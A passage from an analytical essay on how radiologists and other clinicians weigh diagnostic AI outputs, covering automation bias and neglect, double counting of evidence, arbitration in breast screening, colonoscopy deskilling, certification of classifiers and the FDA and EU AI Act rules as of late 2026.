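Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment can't exclude either no effect or the possibility that explanations removed half the harm. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Jabbour and colleagues offer the better evidence on how general clinicians respond to a faulty model, while the Milan experiment raises the possibility that breast specialists can make better use of heatmaps.

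Other studies are just as divided. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a classifier. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, but the further rise was not statistically significant.

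Even if explanations have an average effect close to zero, they could help in some cases and harm in others. An explanation may lead a reader to reject a wrong output, as developers hope, or make a wrong output more convincing. A hospital that wants to know whether its heatmaps are useful should therefore separately measure how often readers switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one and how often they reject correct outputs.

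### Who should go first?

Another possible safeguard is to hide the AI's output until the reader has committed to a diagnosis. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls reading first the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But in his team's experiment, the order made little difference. Without heatmaps, readers moved to the wrong suggestion in 34% of cases when they read the image first and in 36% when they saw the suggestion first.

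In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing radiologists a classifier's output before and after they made their own diagnoses. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing it. These eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of those that disagreed with the classifier.

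The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the findings that experts are least likely to dispute.

| | Output shown from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 96% | 94% |
| Classifier wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who read first were better at resisting wrong outputs but made less use of correct ones. These differences are small and uncertain. Over all findings, the two groups were 90% and 91% accurate, while the classifier alone reached 94%. Reading first moved these radiologists towards their own opinion whether or not it was right, so it did not solve the problem of how much weight to give the output.

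People who record a first reading don't always stick to it so firmly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents read 112 mammography examinations, then reread them four weeks later while seeing a classifier's output and their own earlier answers. The residents changed their category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of the breasts that two experts had called suspicious, the residents called 72.0% suspicious at first and 82.3% on rereading. Nobody reread the images without the output, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

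Researchers need a first reading, made before the reader sees the AI output, to detect a switch, but asking for one may make the reader less likely to switch. Studies that record first readings may therefore underestimate over-reliance in clinics where the output is on the screen from the start.

### How much weight did the outputs deserve?

Following a wrong output can be rational, because the reader can't see which outputs are wrong. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A radiologist who began with no idea of the system's accuracy could apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after *k* successes in *n* trials as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). She would then put the chance that the next suggestion is right at 11/12, or about 92%. If she knew that she rated about 80% of mammograms correctly herself,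 she would have good reason to defer to the system in most disagreements.

The later suggestions were right only 70% of the time, so the experiment encouraged the radiologists to trust them too much. The radiologists could still have noticed errors by checking the mammograms, and the most experienced noticed them more often. The inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion (70%) than they did by judging which ones to follow (about 62%). They followed most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

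Measures of reliance often conflict. A person who does worse with AI than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little, yet most of her mistakes may come from accepting wrong outputs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this conflict to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. No one could meet that standard without already knowing the answer.

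Another way to measure over-reliance is to compare the reader with an ideal reader who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A reader's reliance is the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she adopts its output. She over-relies if that share is higher than the ideal reader's and under-relies if it is lower.

The radiologist with 1,000 cases made 14 errors by following wrong outputs and had 60 of her own errors corrected, so seeing the output lowered her total from 130 errors to 84. To judge her reliance, we need to know how well she could have told correct outputs from wrong ones in the 170 disagreements. Suppose the classifier labels each output as high or low confidence, and she has no other way to tell them apart.

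| Disagreements | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence output | 90 | 20 |
| Low-confidence output | 10 | 50 |

If all errors are equally bad, the ideal reader follows every high-confidence output and otherwise keeps her own reading. Following wrong outputs leads her to make 20 errors, compared with the radiologist's 14, but following correct ones fixes 90 of her own. She ends with 60 errors, including the 30 cases in which both first opinions were wrong. She follows the classifier in 110 of the 170 disagreements (65%), while the radiologist followed it in 74 (44%). By this measure, the radiologist relied on the classifier too little. A study that counted only switches from right to wrong would have reported automation bias instead.

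Guo and colleagues also separate errors caused by how often a reader follows the classifier from errors caused by which outputs the reader chooses to follow. A reader who could follow only 74 outputs, but chose the best ones, would make about 83 errors. So 23 of the radiologist's 24 avoidable errors came from following the classifier too seldom, and only one came from choosing the wrong outputs to follow. The pathologists who ignored low confidence scores had trouble choosing which outputs to follow. Asking them to trust the classifier less overall would have lost some of its corrections, whereas teaching them to read the scores could have prevented errors without losing those corrections.

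Automation bias therefore has to be measured against how much clinicians should rely on the classifier's output, which varies with the clinician, the kind of call and the patients. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, reports how often each was right when radiologists and a classifier disagreed. The proportions below are calculated from its counts.

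| Reader | Classifier right when it alone said "cancer" | Classifier right when it alone said "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 157 of 236 (67%) | 17 of 83 (20%) |
| Senior residents | 215 of 297 (72%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Junior residents | 502 of 683 (73%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

Junior residents in this study had reason to defer to the classifier more often than consultants did, so a higher rate of deference among juniors isn't by itself a sign of bias. All three groups had more reason to accept the classifier's mark on a finding they had missed than to drop their own suspicion because the classifier hadn't marked it.

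Those shares would be very different in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. A radiologist who sided with the classifier in two thirds of such disagreements would have been about right in Singapore but far too trusting in the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, where only about one in 122 of the cases flagged by the classifier alone were cancer.

Distrust of a tool also has to be compared with how often the tool is right. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 said they trusted it when it agreed. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. If most of the tool's disagreements with the radiologists are false alarms, their doubt is justified, even though it looks like automation neglect.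 A hospital could find out by checking which of the disputed alerts turned out to be bleeds.

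## Does a clinician who checks the output do better than the classifier alone?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that a radiologist who checked a classifier's output was, on average, no more accurate than the better of the two alone. Hospitals that ask for such checks usually expect the pair to do better than either alone, because each can catch some of the other's mistakes and the radiologist knows things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

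### An accurate classifier that did not help

The radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with a classifier's predictions, the X-ray with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or all three. For each finding, they estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once, but 68 read the same patients both with and without the predictions.

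The classifier, CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached an AUC of 0.88, so those estimates contained information that the predictions lacked. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though it brought their estimates 18.3% closer to the predictions. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

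On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The classifier's predictions helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure on her own. They did harm when the classifier gave a middling probability, and when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the losses. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the group was about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the images.

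"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the panel was probably the best standard available, and the results held under several other definitions of the standard. But the panel members had read the clinical history, so a radiologist who also read it might have agreed with them more often even where it misled everyone. This makes the benefit of the history less certain than the result that the predictions didn't help. CheXpert is also an academic classifier from 2019. Radiologists could gain more from a better one, but they would still have to combine its output with their own reading.

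### Two mistakes in combining the readings

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model from the economist David Grether. It starts from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the product of odds and likelihood ratio into a sum, and the model gives each part a weight:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the output's likelihood ratio given her own reading. Even with equal weights, a more accurate classifier has more influence, because its outputs have likelihood ratios further from 1. In this model, automation bias means that *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect means that *b* is less than *d*.

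Automation neglect, or giving the classifier's output too little weight, can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse if she gives her own reading its full weight. She adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the output changes her decision, an ideal reader would have changed it too. Automation bias can make decisions worse because she may adjust too far. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the output and 0.88 for their own reading. This is clear automation neglect, yet the classifier's predictions sometimes made them less accurate.

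The explanation is a second mistake, double counting, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the output as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 50% because of a shadow on the lung. The classifier's output is 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, that looks like evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. But the classifier has processed the same shadow. Suppose that, among patients whom she puts at 50%, an output of 30% is twice as common in those without the finding as in those with it. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and her estimate should fall to 33%. If she instead uses the ratio of nearly 4 with the weight of 0.26, her estimate rises to 59%.

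The radiologists made errors of this kind. On average, they raised their estimates after seeing predictions between 20% and 60%, when an ideal reader would have lowered them. For each pair of readings, Agarwal and colleagues compared the evidence the output actually gave with the evidence it would have given if it were independent of the radiologist's reading, and they sorted the pairs by the result. The table shows how seeing the output changed the average error, in percentage points.

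| Evidence from the output if treated as independent | Share of readings | Radiologists | Ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by their shares, the radiologists' three figures add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the average effect was so small.

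Encouraging radiologists to trust the classifier more would therefore be a poor remedy on its own. In the example, a radiologist who gave the output its full weight but still treated it as independent would go from 50% to 79%, even further from the correct 33%. Giving the output too little weight partly offsets the error of counting the same shadow twice.

### Which radiologists benefit?

Even if the average effect is zero, a hospital might be able to give the output only to radiologists who benefit from it. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions, but it is hard to identify them in advance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Without the classifier, errors ranged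 from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict who would benefit. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, but this finding does not cover the net effect of right and wrong suggestions together.

Skill did not reliably predict the effect either. Some radiologists do badly without the classifier only because they are unlucky with a few cases, and they improve on those cases the next time with or without help. Measuring unaided accuracy and benefit on the same cases can therefore make weaker radiologists seem to gain most. When Yu and colleagues used separate sets of cases for the two measurements, the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was no longer statistically significant. The size of the classifier's own error mattered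 more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the very few cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by about 17 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the predictions. That fits the model, since a reader has to know how accurate her own reading is before she can weigh it against the classifier's prediction. For now, to find out whether a particular radiologist benefits, a hospital would have to test her with and without the classifier.

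### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists can't combine the two readings well, a hospital could instead decide case by case who reads. Agarwal and colleagues worked out such a delegation rule for cloudy areas in the lungs. The rule looks at the classifier's prediction and gives the case to the classifier alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the prediction, whichever has the lowest

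cost of a missed finding × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

A false alarm counts half as much as a missed finding, because the radiologists' recommendations implied that trade-off. A radiologist's reading costs $10, and the classifier's costs nothing.

If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the classifier should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to about 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the prediction. The classifier keeps the cases where it is confident because it did better on them than radiologists who had seen its output. Radiologists did better when it was uncertain. The version of the rule with the fewest errors saved $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read everything, and was more accurate.

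An ideal reader would change this result. Once missed findings cost more than $100, many more cases would go to a reader who sees the prediction. Even at $10,000, the classifier would decide 21% of cases alone, because the ideal reader would always agree with it in those cases.

Because the rule lets the classifier decide alone when it is confident, nobody sees the cases in which it is confidently wrong. For example, a classifier that relied on chest drains could be confident that an untreated collapsed lung was normal, and the radiologist, who would be likely to notice the error, would never see the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues also considered one finding at a time. If a radiologist has to look at the same X-ray for another reason, letting the classifier decide about the cloudy areas saves her little time.

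Despite the experiment's result, assisted reading can help, as it did in the MASAI trial. In that trial, the classifier marked suspicious areas instead of listing probabilities, and its scores also determined which mammograms needed two readers. Whether assistance helps seems to depend on the task, the display and how a service divides the work.

### What arbitration keeps and what it discards

Breast screening already has a formal check on the classifier, called arbitration. In the British study by Warren and colleagues, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. Some cases came from the usual system of two human readers, and in others the classifier had replaced the second reader. The table shows the share of cancers flagged before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a cancer counted as flagged if either reader had flagged it.

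| | Two human readers, before | After | Human and classifier, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

With the classifier's help, the service would have flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers before arbitration, about twice as many as with two human readers. After arbitration, only 12 were still flagged, and the advantage over two human readers had nearly disappeared. Arbitration removed most of the false alarms, as intended, but it also dismissed many of the cancers that the classifier could have helped find earlier.

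The check also took time. Replacing the second reader cut the number of ordinary readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, total reading time still fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

On the larger set of archived NHS images, the same classifier used alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 49.2% and 96.8% for the human reader, classifier and arbitration together. Among 10,000 women with the cancer rate in Warren and colleagues' study, the classifier alone would flag about 8 more women with cancer and about 250 more without it. These numbers are approximate because the samples differ. The check therefore avoids about 30 false alarms for each additional cancer missed, and whether that is better than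 using the classifier alone depends on the action threshold.

Even those 8 cancers overstate the loss, because the classifier can flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place on her image. It flagged 27% of women with interval cancers but marked the cancer in 16%. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 29% and 15%.

### Which overrulings were justified?

The arbitrators overruled the classifier on 93 women who turned out to have cancer. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because the arbitrators could judge only the images and marks in front of them. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was and could compare its location with the classifier's boxes.

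| What the classifier had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only other areas | 36 |

In the last group, the arbitrators correctly rejected a box around tissue that was not cancerous. If they had recalled the woman, further tests might have found the cancer elsewhere in her breasts, but that would have been luck, much like a correct positive call caused by a chest drain.

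In many other cases the arbitrators had evidence that the classifier lacked. The classifier processed only the current mammogram, but three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier images. The arbitrators said these images changed their decision in about two thirds of such cases, or roughly half of the 93. If the earlier images showed no change, that was a reasonable ground for overruling the classifier, and Lange's rule allows this kind of exception. The absence of change sometimes misleads, though, because some cancers grow slowly.

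The arbitrators more likely made real mistakes with the 24 women who had a single, correct box, especially if they had no earlier images. The same is true of 13 of the 93 whose cancers the original screening had found, since people had already recognised those cancers on the same mammograms. But the arbitrators also dismissed about 26 such cancers in the cases read by two people, so distrust of the classifier can't be the whole explanation.

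Of the 2,400 women for whom the arbitrators overruled the classifier, 2,307 (96%) stayed free of cancer. The arbitrators were therefore justified in believing that a woman they declined to recall probably had no cancer. It is less clear whether they should have recalled her. About 3.9% of these women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, which is above the illustrative 2% threshold for recall. The figure is almost exactly 2% if we count only the cancers that the classifier is known to have marked.

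An average so close to the threshold suggests that the arbitrators should have recalled some of these women and not others. The classifier's boxes came without scores, so the arbitrators had little help in telling the two groups apart. False boxes may also have made them trust the classifier less. Where they overruled it on a woman with cancer, it had drawn an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 arbitrators said that the classifier was unreliable because it marked too many calcium deposits. They could have been right about most of those marks and still have dismissed the few that indicated cancer.

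### Remedies

Warren and colleagues suggest that the classifier could display a confidence value for each box, name the type of abnormality, take earlier mammograms into account and make fewer false marks. These changes would give arbitrators better reasons for following or rejecting a mark. A service could also send women with very high scores straight to further tests without arbitration, which would take some decisions away from arbitrators.

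The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made these errors despite some training. They learned how accurate the classifier was, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. The arbitrators in the British study watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases with the correct answers. Neither group learned, case by case, what the output added to their own reading. A radiologist needs to know this to avoid counting the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and once in the classifier's output. In a better exercise, she would commit to an estimate, see the output, revise her estimate and then learn the result. Warren and colleagues recommend feedback on outcomes, and Agarwal and colleagues call for research on training, but neither study tested whether such training works.

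A hospital could also use a formula to combine the two judgments. The radiologist would state her probability without seeing the classifier's, and a program would merge the two, allowing for their overlap. Agarwal and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.88 this way. They warn that radiologists might respond strategically. For example, a radiologist who expected the program to dilute her opinion could exaggerate it, and the formula would then be using estimates that no longer meant what they had before.

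RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol to avoid the combination by dividing the work in one of three ways. AI can go first, for example by collecting the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can go first and leave AI to draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or a service can assign some cases to AI, some to radiologists, and the rest to both. A trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight and have doctors go first when teaching residents.

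The first two arrangements mostly avoid the problem by giving AI tasks other than a second opinion on the image. Only the allocation of cases requires anyone to defer to a classifier's diagnosis, and, like the delegation rule, it could let confident mistakes go unnoticed. The framework is still a proposal, so Rajpurkar and Topol sensibly call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

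Computer scientists have developed models that learn when to hand a case to a person. Agarwal and colleagues cite Mozannar and Sontag (2020) and Bansal and colleagues (2021) as examples. Such a model needs training cases that include people's answers as well as the correct ones, to learn where people do better than the classifier. It could in principle use the whole image, whereas the delegation rule uses only the classifier's prediction. It might learn, for instance, to hand X-rays with an unusual implant to a radiologist even when the classifier is confident. But it learns how a particular group of radiologists performed at a particular time. If they leave or their skills change, the model will hand over the wrong cases.

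### Can the person checking still see what the classifier misses?

Using a classifier might itself change a clinician's skills. A radiologist who relies on one for years gets less practice at finding abnormalities alone, and she can catch the classifier's errors only if she can still recognise them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and a classifier marks possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a classifier in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the classifier was on, so the same doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without it.

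The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the classifier was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers, so a lasting fall of this size would matter.

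A comparison of two periods can't establish that the classifier caused the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion* points out that seasonal changes and other trends could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

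The study drew several replies. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If a classifier reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the classifier is absent or wrong. In the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used a classifier, as if they were waiting for its marks. Budzyń and his co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

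Twenty randomised trials found that using the classifier increased adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials became worse at unassisted colonoscopy because they used the classifier on other patients, part of that gain would come from lower detection in the comparison group. The same could happen in any trial in which clinicians alternate between reading with and without a classifier.

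Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used a classifier. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

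| | Before | With classifier | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The classifier helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. These results don't rule out a loss of skill. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss.

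The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the classifier on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the classifier. That would be good news for a hospital that stops using one, but a radiologist who checks a classifier every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

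A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unassisted detection did not decline over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats this as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The colonoscopy evidence so far is divided, and it may not apply to radiology. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and search a moving picture, whereas a radiologist can study a still image for as long as she likes.

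A clinician who lost skill would also have more reason to defer, because her unaided reading would add less to the classifier's output. Each decision to defer could be justified even as she and the classifier together became less accurate. A hospital that looked only at her assisted readings might not notice the decline, because the classifier would make up for much of her lost skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance separately with and without the classifier, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In radiology, a hospital could also use these sessions to measure how much a radiologist's reading of "normal" should count against a positive result from the classifier, by running the classifier on the same images without showing the radiologist its output.

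## Who must hold the evidence, and is it enough to act on?

Other people make nearly all the measurements a radiologist uses to judge how far to trust a classifier. She can't rerun the MASAI trial, and few clinicians could spot an error in its statistics. Someone else compiles even her own hospital's recall rates. If she believes that a classifier finds most cancers, she is taking other people's word for it, so her justification depends partly on her reasons for relying on them.

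### From the developer to a colleague

An accuracy figure usually passes through several hands before it reaches a clinician.

| Source | What it can add | Its usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the training images, the threshold and the failures found in testing | Profits from good results |
| Journal | Reviewers check the methods and statistics | Reviewers rarely see the software or the images |
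| Regulator | Can demand data and refuse permission to sell | Judges one product for one stated use, at one time |
| Hospital | Can test the classifier on its own machines and patients | May wait years to learn of missed cancers |
| Colleague | Has seen the output on familiar cases | Remembers striking errors better than ordinary successes |

Philosophers call learning from what others tell us "testimony." According to a view that goes back to David Hume, hearers need their own reasons to think a speaker is reliable, while a view that goes back to Thomas Reid lets them accept what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. The two views differ little here, because a vendor's financial interest already gives clinicians a reason to doubt its claims.

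A clinician can find reasons to rely on a study without being able to judge its statistics. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson look at experts' credentials, interests, track records and agreement with one another. In the trial of the retinal classifier IDx-DR, for example, an outside firm kept the results from the manufacturer until the data were final. A primary-care doctor can see why that matters without statistical training.

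Clinicians can easily give too much weight to agreement among sources that rely on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a classifier is equally likely to reach or miss its advertised accuracy. She then reads a favourable study that was four times as likely to appear if the classifier reaches that accuracy as if it doesn't, so she should now be 80% confident that it does. Next she learns that a regulator has cleared the classifier, her hospital has approved it and a colleague recommends it. If all three relied on the same study, she should stay close to 80%, but she will reach 99.6% if she counts each endorsement as independent evidence as strong as the study. A small test on the hospital's own images could add more than all three endorsements, because it would be new evidence.

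### Reasons that the clinician can give

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, fit this chain of sources into computational reliabilism. They accept that a reliable process can give someone knowledge even if she has no idea that it is reliable. But a person deciding whether to rely on an algorithm can't see her situation from outside, so she needs to have reasons for thinking the process is reliable.

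They also argue that the process includes the user. A robot's camera might label an object "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. Similarly, a new doctor who thinks a Transpara score of 10 means certain cancer will form false beliefs from it, while a colleague who understands the score uses it well. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself determine how reliable its users' beliefs are.

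Most users can't assess all this alone, so Schmidt and Blatt propose a division of labour that relies on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to expert scrutiny. Developers would give certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main components, design choices, problems expected in use and the steps taken against them. Certifiers would also check whether users' training equips them to interpret the output. A clinician could then justifiably rely on the certificate, much as she relies on a laboratory's accreditation.

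This describes a working clinician's position better than an account that asks her to weigh reliability indicators herself. But it depends on outsiders being able to scrutinise the certifiers, which is difficult if the evidence stays confidential. A certificate can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The software upgrade that roughly tripled a British programme's recall rate was made to the mammography machines, so a certificate for the classifier would still have appeared valid.

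### What the hospital and the clinician each need to know

Someone has to connect the certificate to local conditions, and a hospital can do this much better than an individual doctor.

| | The hospital should know | The clinician should know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which patients, machines and software versions the vendor tested | What the output is about: a negative result from IDx-DR doesn't rule out glaucoma |
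| Known failures | Results for subgroups, audits of errors and reports from other sites | Signs she can recognise, such as a biopsy clip |
| Local results | Recall rates for each machine, missed cancers and the operating threshold | How often positive and negative calls are right in her clinic |
| Cases outside the tested range | Which machines and upgrades nobody has tested | How to spot such a case and what to do instead |

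The clinician needs to know more than that the product is approved, though she doesn't need the hospital's full records. She can't tell from the approval alone whether to rely on the output for a woman with breast implants. If she knows that the validation study excluded such women, she has a reason to set the output aside, and she may be the only person able to notice that the reason applies.

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles on what doctors need to know. Many called for training in statistics and in detecting AI errors. They disagreed about how well doctors must understand a system's inner workings, and some argued that validated results are enough. The review collects opinions, so it can't show which knowledge improves decisions. The earlier experiments suggest that doctors would gain more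 from learning how to use a low confidence score than from a course on neural networks.

Clinicians may not want to leave the assessment to an institution. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a proposed system for interpreting fetal heart monitoring. The clinicians wanted to evaluate its reliability for themselves, and they cared more about a transparent development process than about the type of institution that built it. None of them had used the system, and the task wasn't image diagnosis. Still, a hospital could meet much of this demand by giving clinicians the information in the right-hand column.

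### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, most image classifiers reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This generally doesn't require a trial showing that patients benefit. The FDA posts a short summary of most clearances, usually written by the vendor, but not the full submission.

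These summaries have often left out basic facts. Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2020 in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). For 126 of the devices, the evidence was entirely retrospective. The documents for 93 didn't report testing at more than one site, and those for 59 didn't give the sample size. Reporting may have improved since then, but Ciurescu and colleagues found in 2026 that the FDA still relied mainly on retrospective reader studies for mammography. A clinician may infer from clearance that officials reviewed evidence for a stated use, but usually not how accurate the classifier will be on her patients.

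The European Union's AI Act differs by adding a duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets its overseers understand its limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

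Most diagnostic classifiers will probably count as high-risk, but these duties don't yet apply to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, partly because the writing of technical standards was delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

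Even after August 2028, a classifier already on the market will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Hospitals must already support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

The oversight duty may also change before it takes effect. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed a reform of device law that would change the list of products the Act covers. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that this reform could take medical devices out of the Act, though the TÜV-Verband represents testing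 companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. The proposal was still under discussion in September.

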